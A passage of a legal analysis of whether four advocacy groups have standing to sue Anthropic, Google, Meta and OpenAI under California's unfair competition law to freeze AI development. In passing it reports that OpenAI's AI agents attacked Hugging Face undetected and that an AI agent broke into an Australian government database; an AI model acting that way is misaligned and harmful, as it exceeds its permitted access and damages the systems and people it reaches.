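If the companies moved the case to federal court and persuaded the judge that the plaintiffs lack federal standing, the judge would have to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it. California's courts would then apply California's test for standing.

The move would also be awkward for the companies. The side that wants a case in federal court has to show that it belongs there, so the companies would have to argue that the four groups had suffered a real injury, which most defendants would rather deny.

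The companies would also need a legal basis for moving the case to federal court. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, but defendants generally can't move a case on that ground if any of them is based in the state where it was filed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. The companies could instead argue that the case depends on federal law, particularly if the hacking claim relies on the federal computer crime statute. Judges accept that argument only in a narrow set of cases. A failed attempt might still delay the lawsuit for months, which would help the companies because they could keep developing AI in the meantime.

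### Could California adopt the federal rule?

The companies have a better argument in the state courts. Evans relied partly on *Havens* and the federal decisions that followed it, calling them persuasive. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the way many of those decisions had read *Havens*. Voters were also told that Proposition 64 borrowed the idea of "injury in fact" from the U.S. Constitution. If the federal meaning has narrowed, the companies can argue that California's should too.

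The plaintiffs can answer that state courts don't have to follow federal limits on standing, and that Evans based the ruling on the wording of the UCL and earlier California cases as well as on *Havens*. Voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, so they could not have meant to adopt a decision from 2024. Evans also pointed out that Proposition 64 borrowed only the federal requirement of an injury and has its own rule about what caused it. Kavanaugh's objection that the associations had not "suffered a concrete injury caused by a defendant's action" is partly about causation.

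I find it hard to see a trial judge accepting the companies' argument, because trial judges must follow the state Supreme Court.

 Only that court can change the 2023 test, and an appeal could take years to get there.

### What could Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance have set aside?

Each group will need to identify what it did in response to the companies, what it would have done instead, and when it made the change. A judge normally assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true at the start of a case, but the groups will need evidence later. A sworn estimate may be enough to get to trial, since the medical association relied on one from its general counsel. But the companies could ask for budgets, calendars and timesheets to test it.

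The plaintiffs must also have been responding to the practice they want to stop. Time spent on something else the same company did wouldn't count. The table below is inferred from the groups' public work and doesn't list what they have told the court.

| Plaintiff | Start of its mission | Work that might count | Companies concerned | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen, Inc. | 1971 | Response to the AI incidents, August and September 2026; letters about Grok, from August 2025 | OpenAI and SpaceX; to a lesser extent Anthropic and Google | Its sister charity may have paid for the time |
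| Heat Initiative | 2023 | Open letter about Meta's chatbot, April 2025 | Meta | The letter was about how a chatbot treats children |
| The Alliance | June 2025 | Any unplanned work on the summer's incidents | Probably OpenAI and Anthropic | It already worked on AI full-time |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund | August 2026, or earlier if it began as Humans First | The October walkout | Mainly OpenAI and Anthropic | Very short history; opposing the companies is its purpose |

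**Public Citizen** has the longest record of the four and the widest range of other work. It can easily show that it existed for reasons other than this lawsuit, and that its work on AI takes time from issues such as drug prices and trade. Its call in September for civil and criminal investigations resembles the medical association's letter to regulators. The three letters about Grok were sent well before the suit, so the companies would find it hard to dismiss them as preparation for it. But the letters were about the government using an unreliable product, and a judge might not connect them to a claim about building more capable ones.

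If the Public Citizen Foundation paid for the hours that J.B. Branch and his colleagues spent on AI, the foundation suffered the loss, and it isn't suing. The Alliance and Irreplaceable may have the same problem with their own sister organisations.

**Heat Initiative** has a genuine mission, but its known work on AI doesn't fit this case well. Its biggest project, the study of chatbots and children, was about Character.AI, which isn't a defendant. The letter about Meta's chatbot concerned a defendant, but not the conduct that a freeze would stop. Heat Initiative would have a stronger argument for standing if it could show that more capable models had created new work for it, such as responding to a wave of more realistic abuse images, and that its campaign against Apple had suffered as a result.

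**The Alliance** was 17 months old when it sued. Its mission is closely related to the case, and an attack by AI agents that their developer failed to notice obviously threatens a group that promotes secure AI. It also had other projects it could have taken staff from, including its count of lost jobs and its work on chip exports. If it can show that it set some of that work aside after July 2026, its claim may be as good as Public Citizen's.

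### What does Irreplaceable divert?

Irreplaceable exists to campaign on AI, so the companies will ask what other work it gave up to oppose them. It can partly answer by citing the 2023 decision. The Court of Appeal had ruled against the medical association because fighting insurers was its normal work, but Evans disagreed. Time spent on work within an organisation's mission can therefore count as a loss if the organisation had planned to spend that time on something else.

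Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Education Fund had planned to spend 1,000 staff hours that autumn helping people oppose local data centres. In late September, news breaks that an AI agent has got into an Australian government database. The fund moves 300 of those hours to advising local officials on protecting their own systems, and another 100 to collecting evidence for its lawyers. It could count the 300 hours towards its right to sue, but not the 100. If it had always planned to spend all 1,000 hours campaigning for a freeze, it could count none of them, because the news would not have changed its plans.

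In 2021, the Ninth Circuit ruled that two advocacy groups in a similar position, Friends of the Earth and the Center for Food Safety, lacked federal standing. They had sued Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, over its advertising, partly under the UCL. Both had long campaigned against antibiotics in farming, and the court found that they had continued their existing work rather than diverting resources in response to the advertisements. The decision doesn't bind California's courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply to Irreplaceable.

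Either side could use the group's published plan as evidence. Irreplaceable could say that it had meant to spend 2026 organising around everyday concerns such as electricity bills, but that the events of September forced it to demand an immediate freeze. The companies could reply that the walkout was the kind of organising it had already planned, with a different message.

Timing is a bigger problem for Irreplaceable. Evans stressed that the medical association's mission "substantially predates" the events behind its lawsuit. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Irreplaceable launched in August. It could rely instead on the incidents that became public in September and October, but its mission would then be only weeks older than the threat, and its lawyers were probably already drafting the complaint. The companies will surely compare it to the Chamber of Commerce's imaginary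 travel group.

That comparison would be unfair in one respect, because Irreplaceable's plan runs to 2030 and doesn't mention suing anyone, which is good evidence that the group wasn't created for this lawsuit. Irreplaceable would also have a stronger case if it were the older Humans First charity under a new name. Otherwise, it looks like the plaintiff most likely to lose on standing, closely followed by Heat Initiative.

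### Is one plaintiff enough?

The case can go on if at least one of the four groups has standing, the legal right to sue. A judge can dismiss the groups that lack it and let the others continue. All four want the same order and none is asking for damages, so dismissing one or two would hardly change what the rest could win.

But at least one of the groups must have standing against each company. The loss has to result from the conduct they are challenging, so time spent responding to OpenAI's agents gives nobody a claim against Meta. This is presumably why the groups say they diverted resources because of *each* company's models. Different groups could have standing against different companies. Based on the groups' known work, their losses are most clearly linked to OpenAI, and the link to Google is among the weakest. A judge could let the case proceed against OpenAI alone, which would leave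 its competitors free to overtake it.

If the court found that none of the four groups could sue, their lawyers could ask to add a plaintiff with a more direct loss. The California Supreme Court allowed this in principle in 2006, in a case already under way when Proposition 64 passed. A business that had paid to repair its systems after an attack by AI agents would be the obvious choice. Hugging Face might qualify, but its business is hosting AI models, so it may not want a freeze. The state attorney general and some local prosecutors could also bring their own UCL cases without showing any loss.
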